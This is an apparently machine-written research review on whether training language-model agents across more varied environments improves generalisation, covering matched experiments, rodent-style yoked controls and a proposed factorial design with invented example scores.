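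Temporary text hints during training helped more in environments that require a series of moves than in those that require a single answer. The program gave the agent descriptions and rules at first and gradually withdrew them. With the chosen 30 environments, the hints raised the score for series of moves from 12.2 to 16.8 and the success rate on single answers from 21.0% to 22.1%.

### One coding environment or four

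*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang et al., 2026) compared training on one environment with training on four. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds 1. In *induction*, the model sees a hint and two examples (3 gives 7, and 5 gives 11) and has to write the program. In *deduction*, it sees the program and the input 3 and has to predict the output. In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output 7 and has to find an input that produces it. In *fuzzing*, it has to find a valid input that makes a program fail a test.

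Two agents started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. One trained on 20,000 induction problems, and the other trained on 5,000 problems from each of four environments. The agent trained on four environments did significantly better on two mathematics benchmarks, which neither agent had trained for. On a programming benchmark, it was slightly less likely to succeed in a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

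More problems of the same kind would probably not have produced this gain. In a separate experiment, Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000 and found little improvement. But one of the added environments alone could explain the gain. Deduction requires the model to calculate a result step by step, much as a mathematics problem does. The answer is a value in all three added environments and in the mathematics benchmarks, but a program in induction. An agent trained on 20,000 deduction problems might have done just as well in mathematics as the agent trained on all four environments.

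Sancaktar and colleagues trained on only one environment by itself, induction, so they can't rule this out. Three more runs, each with 20,000 problems from one of the other environments, would show whether the mixture beats its best component. Another four runs, each leaving out one environment, would show whether the gain disappears when any particular one is removed.

Difficulty is another possible explanation. The induction problems were mostly easy, and training on them improved results on easy programming problems but worsened results on medium ones. The agent trained on four environments did not get worse on medium problems. In another experiment, training on medium problems alone worked as well as or better than training on easy ones, although learning was a little slower. If the three added environments contained fewer very easy problems, their difficulty could explain some of the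 benefit that Sancaktar and colleagues credit to variety.

They report a similar pattern with a model from another family, but there they compared against 25,000 real programming problems instead of one synthetic environment, so the two training sets differed in the source of their problems as well as in variety.

### A newer experiment with three seeds

He and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment on agents that solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. They increased the number of environments from 8 to 256 while keeping the same 10,240 tasks, 1,000 updates and 2,048,000 attempts. The number of tokens varied by less than 4%. They trained every agent with three random seeds.

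Their environments differ in how the tool works. For example, one tool remembers variables between calls and another does not, and some cut off printed output after 200 characters. If $p$ is the share of test problems an agent solves, the researchers define its loss as $L=-\log p$ and fit

$$L=L_\infty+K D^{-\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the number of environments and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however many there were. For the 8-billion-parameter model, $\alpha$ was 0.41, so each doubling of the number of environments removed about 25% of the avoidable loss ($1-2^{-0.41}$). The same calculation gives about 16% for doubling the number of tasks and 7% for doubling the number of attempts at each task.

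They also ran a placebo test, increasing the number of random seeds for generating content from 8 to 256 without changing how the tool worked. Each doubling removed only about 5% of the avoidable loss. This is good evidence that the gain depends on real differences between environments and not just on new content.

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained two agents to fix bugs in 64 environments each. One agent's environments were 64 variants of a single software project, and the other's were 8 variants of each of 8 projects. When tested on entirely different projects, the first agent solved 18.0% of problems and the second solved 26.1%. The set with eight projects is more likely to include one that resembles the test, but the result still shows that useful variety can change a great deal while the number of environments stays the same.

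He et al. classify the collection Zeng et al. used as a source of new tasks rather than new environments. On that view, the result with 256 text environments shows the value of training on more kinds of problem within one world, but provides little evidence about training on new worlds.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments differ in several ways that could each change the outcome.

| | Zeng and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Sancaktar and colleagues | He and colleagues |
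|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent works with | Text | Pictures | Text and code | Text and a Python tool |
| Number of environments | 1 to 256 | 20 to 170 | 1 and 4 | 8 to 256 |
| Problems used in training | 51,200 after 400 updates | 7,680 in the fixed-total runs | 20,000 distinct | 256,000, including repeats |
| Difficulty | Adapts to the agent | Does not adapt in the runs on number | Mostly easy in induction | Fixed set of tasks |
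| Repetition | One set per size, no repeat runs reported | One set per size, no repeat runs reported | One set per condition, number of runs not stated | One series of nested sets, three seeds |
| Test | Held-out environments of the same form | Held-out environments, some with a series of moves | Mathematics and programming benchmarks | Held-out mathematics problems |

Differences in the amount of practice per environment explain part of the disagreement. After 400 updates, the agent with 256 text environments had learned from about 200 useful problems in each. The agent with 170 picture environments had only 45 samples in each, including any that weren't useful. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their environments may not have had enough training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because performance also fell when they gave each environment 256 samples.

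Many of those samples may have taught the agent nothing, because all 16 attempts failed. Zeng and colleagues replaced such puzzles, while in the other experiment every sample counted towards the total. A larger set of environments may well include more that are initially too hard for the agent. *EnvSched* (2026) describes a method that uses an agent's past attempts to choose which environments it practises in next, and reports better results with the same number of attempts per update.

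Zhu and colleagues tried the kind of adaptive difficulty Zeng and colleagues used on the 30 environments they had chosen. It raised the score on tasks that take a series of moves from 12.2 to 13.7 but barely changed success on tasks that take a single answer. They didn't try it on all 170 environments, where uneven difficulty would probably matter more.

The results also depend on the type of test. Every training set in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison improved performance on problems that need a single answer, the only kind that Zeng and colleagues tested. The losses relative to the untrained model were all in environments that require a series of moves, where misreading one picture can ruin the later moves. Running the picture environments again as text, with adaptive difficulty and several random sets of each size, would show whether the decline comes from training on too many environments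 or from having to interpret pictures.

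## Studies that do not hold data or environment type fixed

Researchers have also trained agents on much larger collections of environments without showing that they held the amount of training constant. Others have trained agents in one environment at a time and varied which environment they used. Neither design isolates the effect of variety, but both show other ways a larger or better collection could help.

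### From 0 to 1,978 tool environments

Dong, Lu and colleagues at Renmin University of China and ByteDance built 1,978 environments from material on the web for *Agent-World* (2026). Each environment has a database and, on average, about ten tools for reading or changing it. Booking a flight, for example, might mean checking the inventory, making the booking and updating a calendar. The team compared agents trained on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. They tested the agents on working with a Postgres database, searching the web, using tools over several turns and serving airline customers. The average score across the four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the largest gains between 10 and 500 environments.

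The agent with no environments is a poor baseline. Its average of 18.4% on the four tests is the same as that of Qwen3-8B, the starting model, without further training. The study's main agents first imitated 40,000 recordings from a stronger ByteDance model, then practised 5,000 tasks by reinforcement learning. If the agents in this experiment did the same, their gain over the baseline includes whatever they learned from the recordings. Web search rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, which accounts for half of the rise in the average, and an agent might gain much of that just by learning to call a search tool properly.

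Comparing 10 environments with 1,978 avoids this problem, but Dong and colleagues don't state how many tasks, samples or training steps each agent had. If every agent practised 5,000 tasks, the smallest set supplied 500 per environment and the largest about 2.5, and extra data can't explain the gain. If every environment supplied the same number of tasks, the agent with the largest set had nearly 200 times as many as the agent with the smallest. Zhang and colleagues list *Agent-World* among the methods that increase recorded attempts, tasks and environments together. This fits the second possibility better, although they were classifying the whole method, not this experiment.

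More training can help. After the main training of a larger, 14-billion-parameter agent, Dong and colleagues used a program to find environments where the agent did badly and generate new tasks for them. Two rounds of this raised its Postgres score from 29.5% to 38.1%. The program chose from a pool of only about 100 environments, so most of this gain probably came from targeted training rather than from a larger collection of environments.

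The larger sets are also more likely to contain environments similar to the tests. Many of the environments are based on descriptions of real services that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to software, and the Postgres test comes from a benchmark of such services.

### Subsets of 50, 75 and 85

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, used a much smaller collection of 85 environments and 842 tools. They generated 1,622 conversations for imitation and 953 for reinforcement learning. They then drew random subsets of 50 and 75 environments and trained agents on each subset in both stages. Models of three sizes all got better at using tools over several turns as the number of environments increased.

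The paper doesn't report how many conversations each subset had. If the number fell in proportion to the number of environments, the agents trained on 50 environments had about 1,500 conversations instead of 2,575. They would also have had fewer updates, roughly 105 instead of 180 based on the published settings, because training goes through the reinforcement-learning data a fixed ten times. More data and compute could therefore explain the improvement just as well as more variety could.

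Xu and colleagues found that going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. They interpret this as diminishing returns, but the first step adds 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain should be smaller even if every environment is equally useful.

The source of the environments can matter when their number stays the same. *EnvHarness* (2026) compares three sources of practice environments for an agent that fixes software bugs, using the same number from each. The agent receives written skills drawn from earlier attempts, while its weights stay fixed. It scored 52.1 with skills from existing environments and 50.4 with skills from newly generated ones. Skills from environments adapted to the limits of the agent's ability gave better results than either.

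### Training in one rich environment

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for the properties that make training in one environment useful in others. They trained each agent in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop (an online shop), ALFWorld (a simulated household), SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target). Every agent had 150 updates with 128 attempts each, and the researchers ran every experiment with three seeds. Compute still differed, because attempts could last up to 50 moves in ALFWorld and SciWorld but only 15 in WebShop and Sokoban.

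They measured an environment's richness by the average length of the text describing each situation. They measured planning by the average number of moves the starting model took, counting each failure as 50 moves. The last column below gives the average change in their published success rates, in percentage points, for agents that began from the better-prepared of two starting models.

| Trained in | Characters per situation | Moves per attempt | Average change in the other three |
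|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

Every agent got worse in all three other environments. The losses were smallest after training in the two environments that combined long descriptions with difficult planning. Realism didn't seem to help, since training on the abstract box puzzle led to smaller losses than training in the simulated household.

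Liu and colleagues acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish a pattern. Their measure of richness also depends on how each environment is written down. Their Sokoban puzzle is a six-by-six grid that could be represented with 36 symbols, but they list the coordinates of every wall instead.

The agents also differed in how much they had learned. The ALFWorld agent improved by 60.6 points in its own environment, compared with 20.2 for the SciWorld agent, so it may have changed more. To check this, the researchers trained the Sokoban and SciWorld agents for longer. The two agents' average losses in other environments grew to 4.7 and 4.0 points. That removed most of their advantage over the WebShop agent, but both still lost less than the ALFWorld agent, even though the Sokoban agent had improved more in its own environment than the ALFWorld agent.

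Their next experiment is better evidence because it changes the descriptions without changing the task. In half of the attempts, they added irrelevant details, such as a cracked mug in the household or an advertisement in the shop. Combined scores in the other three environments were higher than after training without these details, by 7% for ALFWorld agents, 33% for WebShop agents and 6% for Sokoban agents. With the other starting model, they report gains of 33 to 43%, but their published scores imply 20 to 30%. Most of the agents still did worse outside their training environment than before training, so the added details mainly made that decline smaller.

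Training in a rich environment is a different treatment from training in a varied set of environments. Sokoban with long descriptions is still a single environment, because every puzzle has the same rules. A set of a hundred one-line puzzles with different rules would be varied but not rich. Comparing agents trained in one simple environment, one rich one, many simple ones and many rich ones would separate the two effects, but Liu and colleagues trained each agent in only one environment. A large collection may produce a better agent partly because it happens to include a few rich environments.

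The irrelevant details change from one attempt to the next, so they add variety in content as well as length, which makes this distinction slightly less clear. Adding the same irrelevant text every time would show whether length alone helps.

### Transfer among five environments

Xi and colleagues found mostly gains, whereas Liu and colleagues found losses. They also trained each agent in a single environment, using WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (a crafting game) and BabyAI (a grid world with simple instructions). The table gives the average change across the four environments each agent had not trained in, for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

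| Trained in | Training tasks | Change elsewhere, 3B | Change elsewhere, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 3,930 | +6.3 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | 4,000 | +4.7 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 444 | −0.7 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 2,420 | +4.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 810 | +1.4 | −3.2 |

The average gain in the other environments was only about 3 points, compared with 15 to 65 points for the 7B model in the environment it trained in. The researchers didn't match the number of tasks, but that number predicts transfer poorly. The 7B model gained most from TextCraft, which had the fewest tasks.

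Two results show how much transfer depends on the pairing of training and test environments. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, apparently because the model had learned to write better search queries. Training in BabyAI lowered the same score to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's list of available actions at every step, which the agent came to rely on. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training.

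Both studies tested transfer between ALFWorld and WebShop in each direction. Agents trained in ALFWorld got worse at WebShop in Liu and colleagues' experiment but better in Xi and colleagues'. Agents trained in WebShop got worse at ALFWorld in Liu and colleagues' experiment, while in Xi and colleagues' the 3B model improved and the 7B model got slightly worse. The studies used different model families, and Liu and colleagues had already given their model some training in WebShop because it could solve almost nothing there. The decline at WebShop in their experiment may therefore come from forgetting a recently learned skill rather than from failing to cope with an unfamiliar environment.

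Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. This comes closer to a test of variety, although the second environment also added data. In their published scores, adding the second environment raised the average for the three remaining environments in 10 of the 20 cases and lowered it in the other 10. The average change was only about 0.3 points.

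The order of training could matter more than the number of environments. Agents that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6% in TextCraft, while agents that trained in the opposite order scored 25.0%. Both trained in the same two environments on the same tasks, so the number of environments or tasks can't explain the difference. Xi and colleagues suggest that the better order worked because it went from easy to hard, but they report no repeat training runs. They also trained an agent on a mix of all five environments, so none of the five was left as an unseen environment to test it in.

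### What developers' reports can show

The developer DeepSeek credits generated agent tasks for some of its model's ability to use tools. In a test described in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company took a version of the model that had learned only by imitation and trained it with reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. This version improved on three tool-use benchmarks. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning covered only search and programming, did not improve on them.

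This is useful evidence that practice on generated tasks can carry over to separately built benchmarks. It doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the generated tasks are probably closer to the benchmarks than search and programming are. DeepSeek could test that effect by training the same starting model on an equal number of tasks from only a few of the generated environments.

Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. The agents in the next table all started from Qwen3-8B. AWM and EnvScaler are other projects that generate tool environments. τ²-Bench tests agents on customer service tasks, and BFCL V4 tests them on a range of tool use. The scores are from Dong and colleagues, and the training figures for AWM and EnvScaler are from Xu and colleagues.

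| Agent | Environments | Tasks or recordings for imitation | Reinforcement-learning tasks | τ²-Bench | BFCL V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | None | None | 26.2% | 40.4% |
| AWM-8B | 526 | None listed | 3,315 | 34.4% | 40.0% |
| EnvScaler-8B | 191 | 9,022 | 2,550 | 37.9% | 47.6% |
| Agent-World-8B | 1,978 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 54.6% | 51.4% |

Dong and colleagues report a score of 61.8% for their own agent on τ²-Bench, but that figure matches the average of only two of the benchmark's three parts. They averaged all three parts for the other agents, and doing the same for their own gives 54.6%.

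Agent-World-8B had the most environments and the best scores, but also the most material to imitate and the most practice tasks. EnvScaler-8B beat AWM-8B with far fewer environments. Imitation may be part of the reason, since it often produced most of the gain in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 33.5% to 44.3% on multi-turn tool use after imitation, then to 48.5% after reinforcement learning. Without imitation, reinforcement learning brought it to only 41.4%, compared with 40.8% for an AWM agent of the same size trained on six times as many environments.

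Even the direction of an effect can depend on who runs the test. On τ²-Bench, Dong and colleagues found that AWM-8B scored 8 points higher than the untrained model, while Xu and colleagues found that it scored 4 points lower.

Released models can also differ in training choices unrelated to environments. Liu and colleagues trained an agent in ALFWorld without letting it reason step by step, and it succeeded in 1.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% for an agent that could reason. If two companies' models differed in this way, someone comparing them could easily wrongly attribute the gap to the number of environments.

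These reports do show how agents perform after training on far larger collections than those in the matched experiments. Zhu and colleagues' agents got worse beyond 60 environments, but Dong and colleagues' kept improving up to 1,978, though more slowly after 500, so a large collection doesn't necessarily make an agent worse. Repeating Dong and colleagues' experiment with practice fixed at 5,000 tasks' worth for every collection size, from 10 environments upward, would show how much of the improvement remains.

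## Rodent controls applied to artificial agents

The observer rats at Berkeley lived inside an enriched cage but could not act on anything in it, and their brains stayed much like those of isolated rats. AI researchers can run a stricter version of this control by giving two networks exactly the same data while only one chooses the actions that produce it.

### Learning from another agent's experience

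Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney based the design of *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) on a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. One kitten walked around, and its movements carried a second kitten along so that both saw the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed adequate vision.

In the "tandem" version, two networks learn an Atari game. Only the active network plays, and both learn from the records of its play, in the same batches and order. The researchers tried this on 57 games, with up to 200 million steps of play in each. The active network learned to play well from these data, but the passive one generally did not. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different actions as best in more than 75% of situations on average.

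The networks in each pair started with different random weights, which might have affected the results. So the researchers also trained a single agent, copied it, and froze the original. The frozen original kept playing, and the copy learned from its play. The copy began exactly as good as the original, but its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

These networks estimate how much reward each possible action will lead to. The active network mostly takes the actions it rates highest, so the passive network has little data for estimating the value of the others. If an active network's estimate for jumping off a ledge were too high, it would jump, lose the game and lower the estimate. A passive network with the same error would jump only in the test, when it can no longer learn. The other results fit this explanation. The passive network did better when the active one took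 more random actions, but more updates on the same data made the passive network worse. The gap shrank substantially when the passive network took 10 to 20% of its data from its own play, and closed when it took half.

*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) reports a related problem in groups of agents that explore in different ways and pool their data. Each agent produces only a small part of the data it learns from. In one test, two agents learned from the same batches of data, most of which one agent had generated. The other agent did significantly worse. More varied data can therefore hurt an agent if other agents produced most of it.

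A passive language model can do much better, depending on how it learns. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every attempt that a 1.7-billion-parameter model made during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, mostly in mathematics, then gave the attempts in the same order to a fresh copy of the starting model. When the copy repeated the original reinforcement-learning updates, its score on a mathematics test rose at first, then fell almost to zero by step 100. Its scores on four benchmarks stayed within about one percentage point of the original's on average when it instead learned to imitate all the attempts, including the wrong ones.

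The reason lies in how reinforcement learning treats below-average attempts, which it makes less likely. Let $\pi$ be the model that made the attempts, $\pi^{+}$ the distribution of its correct attempts, and $\hat\pi$ the copy. On each problem, the copy's average update increases

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\hat\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

where KL measures how poorly the second distribution matches the first. The first term pulls the copy toward correct attempts, and the second pushes it away from the model that made them. While the two models are identical, the push is zero. Once they differ at all, even through rounding errors, the push can widen the difference with every update. Imitation has only a pull.

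The order of the attempts also matters. When the researchers replayed them in reverse, the copy's mathematics score rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the copy imitated earlier and earlier attempts. A yoked learner should therefore receive its partner's experience in the original order.

Passive learning can also be enough if the learner can act during the test. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) argues that an agent can learn from recordings how to run experiments, then run its own. For example, it might learn to press each button once before choosing, a strategy that would also work on a machine that none of the recordings showed.

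### Rewards that ignore the answer

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, yoked only the rewards instead of the whole experience. The design follows a 1967 experiment in which pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. The psychologist Russell Church had identified a flaw in such designs in 1964. The two animals are different individuals, and each outcome fits the behaviour of the animal in control better than its partner's. This biases the comparison, and testing more pairs does not remove the bias. Two copies of one language model avoid the problem because they start out identical.

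In the first experiment, a small model played a game with two buttons, A and B. One copy usually earned a reward for pressing B and then A. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it pressed. Both then learned a new version of the game. The copies with control improved by 4.0 points more than their twins and had an advantage in all eight pairs. Copies that had not learned from any rewards improved about as slowly as the yoked twins. This third group served as a baseline, like the rats in ordinary colony cages, and the comparison showed that control helped and that lacking it did little harm.

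The copies with control had also practised different answers, and this accounts for much of their advantage. Copies that only imitated those answers gained 3.35 points over the no-reward group, compared with 3.81 for copies with control. For the second experiment, Schulz therefore wrote all the answers in advance. Both copies in each pair trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards followed a rule. That copy learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.7 points. Schulz notes that the advantage may come from any training that pushes the answers consistently in one direction, which random rewards don't do.

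The evidence comes from small models and button games, but it suggests another problem with counting samples. A faulty checker gives rewards that don't depend on the answer. If a large collection contains more environments with faulty checkers than a small one, agents trained on the two collections could receive the same number of samples and rewards but different amounts of useful training.

### Chicks and networks in matching rooms

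Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has given animals and neural networks matching surroundings. Wood hatched 35 chicks in the dark and raised each one alone in a white chamber, where the only object was a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, he showed each chick its familiar object and an unfamiliar one from 12 ranges of viewing angle, 11 of them new. The chicks recognised their object from the new angles.

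In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine. They recorded what a simulated agent saw as it moved around, then used the images to train networks that started with random weights.

| | Chicks | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | White chamber, one object | Virtual copy of the chamber |
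| Images in training | Roughly 3 million in the first week | Up to 80,000 |
| Who chose the movements | The chick | A simulated agent, not the network |
| Sight of its own body | Yes | No |
| Test | Which screen the chick stayed near | A classifier, usually trained with labels, read the network's output |

The researchers matched the environment but not the amount of data, because there is no agreed way to count a chick's training images. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) matches the chicks' situation more closely, because its artificial agents themselves moved through the virtual chambers.

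Networks trained with five learning methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Untrained networks also beat guessing, scoring 60.1% with 10 layers and 76.1% with 34. Training with the best of the methods added 28.8 points to the smaller network's score but only 4.2 to the larger one's. Without the untrained baseline, a reader would attribute much of the effect of the network's structure to the chamber.

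The closest parallel to EC and IC is another experiment in the same paper. The researchers trained some networks on chamber images and others on the same number of natural images, taken from cameras that adults wore during ordinary activities. Seven of the 11 kinds of network did better after training on the natural images, two did better after the chamber images, and two showed no significant difference. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the two groups performed at similar levels. However, the test took place in the chamber, with the object used to train the chamber group. The networks trained on natural images usually did better even though the chamber was new to them, so the result favours variety more than that conclusion suggests. A test in a setting new to both groups would be fairer.

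In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) removed one kind of visual variety at a time and trained each network on 80,000 images from a chamber with one object. After seeing the full range of views, all but the smallest transformers grouped new objects by shape instead of colour. When the images lacked head movements or smooth travel between places, the transformers mostly failed to do this fully. Convolutional networks, which have built-in assumptions about spatial structure, learned shape in nearly every condition, so the amount of variety needed depends on the kind of learner.

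One medium-sized transformer unexpectedly learned shape from a restricted set of views, so the researchers trained ten more on those views and ten more on the full range. Four of the ten trained on restricted views learned shape, compared with nine of the ten trained on the full range. If those are the true rates, running each condition once would show no difference 42% of the time.

Agents that choose their own actions also learn from what their training environment contains. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) built on a comparison of how people from Padua and Salt Lake City navigate. They trained agents in a maze whose shortcut was open in a fixed share of episodes. After training, agents that had found it open 10% of the time used it in about half of the tests where it was open, while those that had found it open at least 30% of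 the time almost always used it. Every agent trained for six million steps after it began to succeed. Agents with fewer open shortcuts typically took longer to reach that point, so they had more practice in total but still did worse. However, the groups differed in how much they had practiced using the shortcut, which is the skill the test measured.

### Removing material from the training text

Language-model researchers have isolated the effects of particular experiences by removing them from the training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes comparing otherwise identical models, one trained on a full text and the other on a filtered version. In one case, the filter removes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here". Researchers then test whether the model trained without such sentences can still tell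 grammatical ones from ungrammatical ones.

Filters can miss some of the examples they are meant to remove from training data. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" and found that the retrained models still preferred the normal word order to scrambled versions. To check whether a few missed phrases had taught the models this preference, the researchers replaced 300 of the phrases, about 12% of those detected, with scrambled versions. If a few examples were enough to teach a word order, the models should have learned the scrambled one, but they still favoured the normal one.

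Removing text also reduces the amount of data, though usually not by much. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) used five filters to study the phrase "let alone". The narrowest removed 2,312 sentences and the broadest about 180,000, a little over 1% of the text.

A researcher could use the same method to remove text about mazes from a model's pretraining data before testing the model in one. This would be harder than removing "let alone", because a model could also learn about mazes from route-finding programs, descriptions of hedge gardens and directions to the station.

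### Crossing variety with volume

An experimenter could combine these controls to test environment diversity in language-model agents. The core of the experiment is four training runs:

| | 8,000 samples in total | 64,000 samples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 environments | 400 from each | 3,200 from each |
| 160 environments | 50 from each | 400 from each |

Runs in the same column have the same total number of samples, and the top-left and bottom-right runs have the same amount of practice per environment. The four runs therefore provide both of the usual contrasts.

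Suppose the four agents solve these percentages of puzzles in unfamiliar environments. The scores are invented: 30 for 20 × 400, 34 for 160 × 50, 36 for 20 × 3,200 and 50 for 160 × 400. Let $V_8$ and $V_{64}$ be the effects of variety with 8,000 and 64,000 samples. Then

$$V_8=34-30=4,\qquad V_{64}=50-36=14,$$

and the average effect of variety is 9 points. More samples add 6 points with 20 environments and 16 with 160, an average of 11. The **interaction** measures how much the effect of variety depends on volume:

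$$I=V_{64}-V_8=14-4=10.$$

A developer who went straight from 20 × 400 to 160 × 400 would see a gain of 20 points, but the share due to variety depends on the order in which variety and data are added. Variety contributes 4 points if the developer adds it first and 14 if the developer adds it after the data. Both figures are correct, and they differ because 10 of the 20 points appear only when the agent has the added variety and the added data together.

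Other patterns would mean different things. All the scores below are invented too.

| Pattern | 20 × 400 | 160 × 50 | 20 × 3,200 | 160 × 400 | Average effect of variety | Average effect of volume | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety helps more with more data | 30 | 34 | 36 | 50 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Only variety matters much | 30 | 40 | 31 | 41 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Only volume matters | 30 | 30 | 41 | 41 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
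| Either is nearly enough | 30 | 40 | 40 | 42 | 6 | 6 | −8 |
| Variety hurts, then helps | 30 | 24 | 36 | 46 | 2 | 14 | 16 |

In the Berkeley experiments, company and mazes resembled the fourth pattern, since each added less for rats that already had the other. In the last pattern, variety causes a loss of 6 points with little data and a gain of 10 with more, so its average effect is a gain of only 2. Lin and colleagues' water-pouring robots showed this kind of reversal when they trained in 32 places instead of 8.

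An interaction can also come from the scale of measurement. If variety raises one score from 10% to 20% and another from 20% to 40%, the interaction is 10 percentage points, but there is no interaction when the scores are compared as ratios, because both doubled. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results.

### The other arms

Testing an untrained copy of the model would show whether training in few environments improved or worsened performance. If the untrained copy scored 33%, training would have lowered the score of the 20 × 400 agent in the first pattern by 3 points, and most of the 4-point advantage of variety at that volume would come from avoiding that loss.

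Two runs with 64 environments, using 125 or 1,000 samples from each, would show how performance changes with the number of environments. Zhu and colleagues' agents did best with 60 environments and much worse with 160. In a case like that, comparing only 20 environments with 160 could suggest that variety has no effect.

The yoked arm needs two fresh copies of the model. One imitates the recorded attempts of the 160 × 400 agent, and the other imitates those of the 20 × 3,200 agent. If the gap between the copies in unfamiliar environments matches the gap between the original agents, learning from the records is enough to gain the benefit of variety. If the gap disappears, agents probably have to act in varied environments themselves to benefit from them. Comparing the copies with each other also cancels much of any general handicap from passive learning. The copies learn by imitation because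 Sheng and colleagues' results suggest that repeating the reinforcement-learning updates might ruin both of them.

Training a separate agent on each environment would show whether training on the mixture beats training on its best single environment. With 8,000 samples per environment, the set of 160 would take 1.28 million samples, nearly nine times as many as the four core runs. It would be more practical to do this for the set of 20, then retrain on the best few environments with 64,000 samples and new random seeds.

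### Repeats, difficulty and compute

Each repeat of the experiment can work like a litter. The experimenter draws a new set of 160 environments, picks 20 of them at random for the smaller set, and starts every run from identical weights. Both volumes use the same sets. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points between sets and 2 points between repeat runs on the same set, and that the two sets in a repeat can be treated as independent. If a good set helps equally at both volumes, its advantage cancels out of the interaction. Five repeats then give a standard error of about 1.8 points for the interaction and 2.7 for the average effect of variety. That would be enough to detect the 10-point interaction in the first pattern, but it would take about ten repeats for the 4-point effect at 8,000 samples to be twice its standard error.

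Five non-overlapping sets of 160 environments require 800 in total, plus more for testing. *RLVE* has only 400, but the 1,978 in *Agent-World* would be enough if they differ sufficiently. Five repeats of six runs each would use 1.08 million samples, or about 17 million attempts at 16 per sample. That is roughly as many attempts as in eight or nine of He and colleagues' runs, so a well-funded laboratory could afford the main experiment.

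The experimenter should also decide in advance what will count as an effect. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes an experiment on communicating agents that used the same random seeds in every condition and treated each seed as one observation. Before inspecting the yoked agents' results, the researchers set criteria for judging whether those agents responded like the main group. Among other criteria, the response had to be in the same direction as the main group's in at least four of five seeds, and at least half as large on average.

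The two sets should be equally hard for the untrained model, and the puzzles should get harder as each agent improves, as they did in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, the agent with 3,200 samples from each environment might run out of useful practice.

Controlling for compute takes more than one comparison. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) compared two ways of using a stronger model's attempts: imitating them, or combining them with the learner's own attempts in reinforcement learning. With equal use of the stronger model's attempts, the combination peaked at 89.5% accuracy and imitation at 83.2%. With equal training steps, imitation led early and the combination led later. An experimenter who saves copies of each agent throughout training can compare agents both after equal numbers of samples and after equal amounts of computation.

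### Tests at several distances

The first test should use new puzzles from the 20 environments that every agent in a repeat has practised in. The 20 × 400 and 160 × 400 agents have had equal practice in these, so a lower score for the 160 × 400 agents would be direct evidence of negative transfer. The next test should use held-out environments of the same form, excluding any closely related to the training environments. After that, the experimenter can change the tools or how the environment responds, and finally move the agents to a separate world.

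The Animal-AI Environment could provide that last test for agents that can work from images. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater et al., 2023) describes a virtual arena with ramps, tunnels, movable boxes and rewards that stand in for food. It includes 900 tasks adapted from research on animal cognition, covering spatial reasoning, working memory, number and tool use. All the tasks share one arena and one set of physical rules, so together they would add only one distant world to the test.

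Each test should measure both an agent's initial performance and how fast it improves with practice. In Schulz's first experiment, the copies with control started behind their twins on two of the four answer patterns but were ahead after four updates, so measuring only initial performance would have ranked the slower learners higher on those patterns.

### Exact copies with a past

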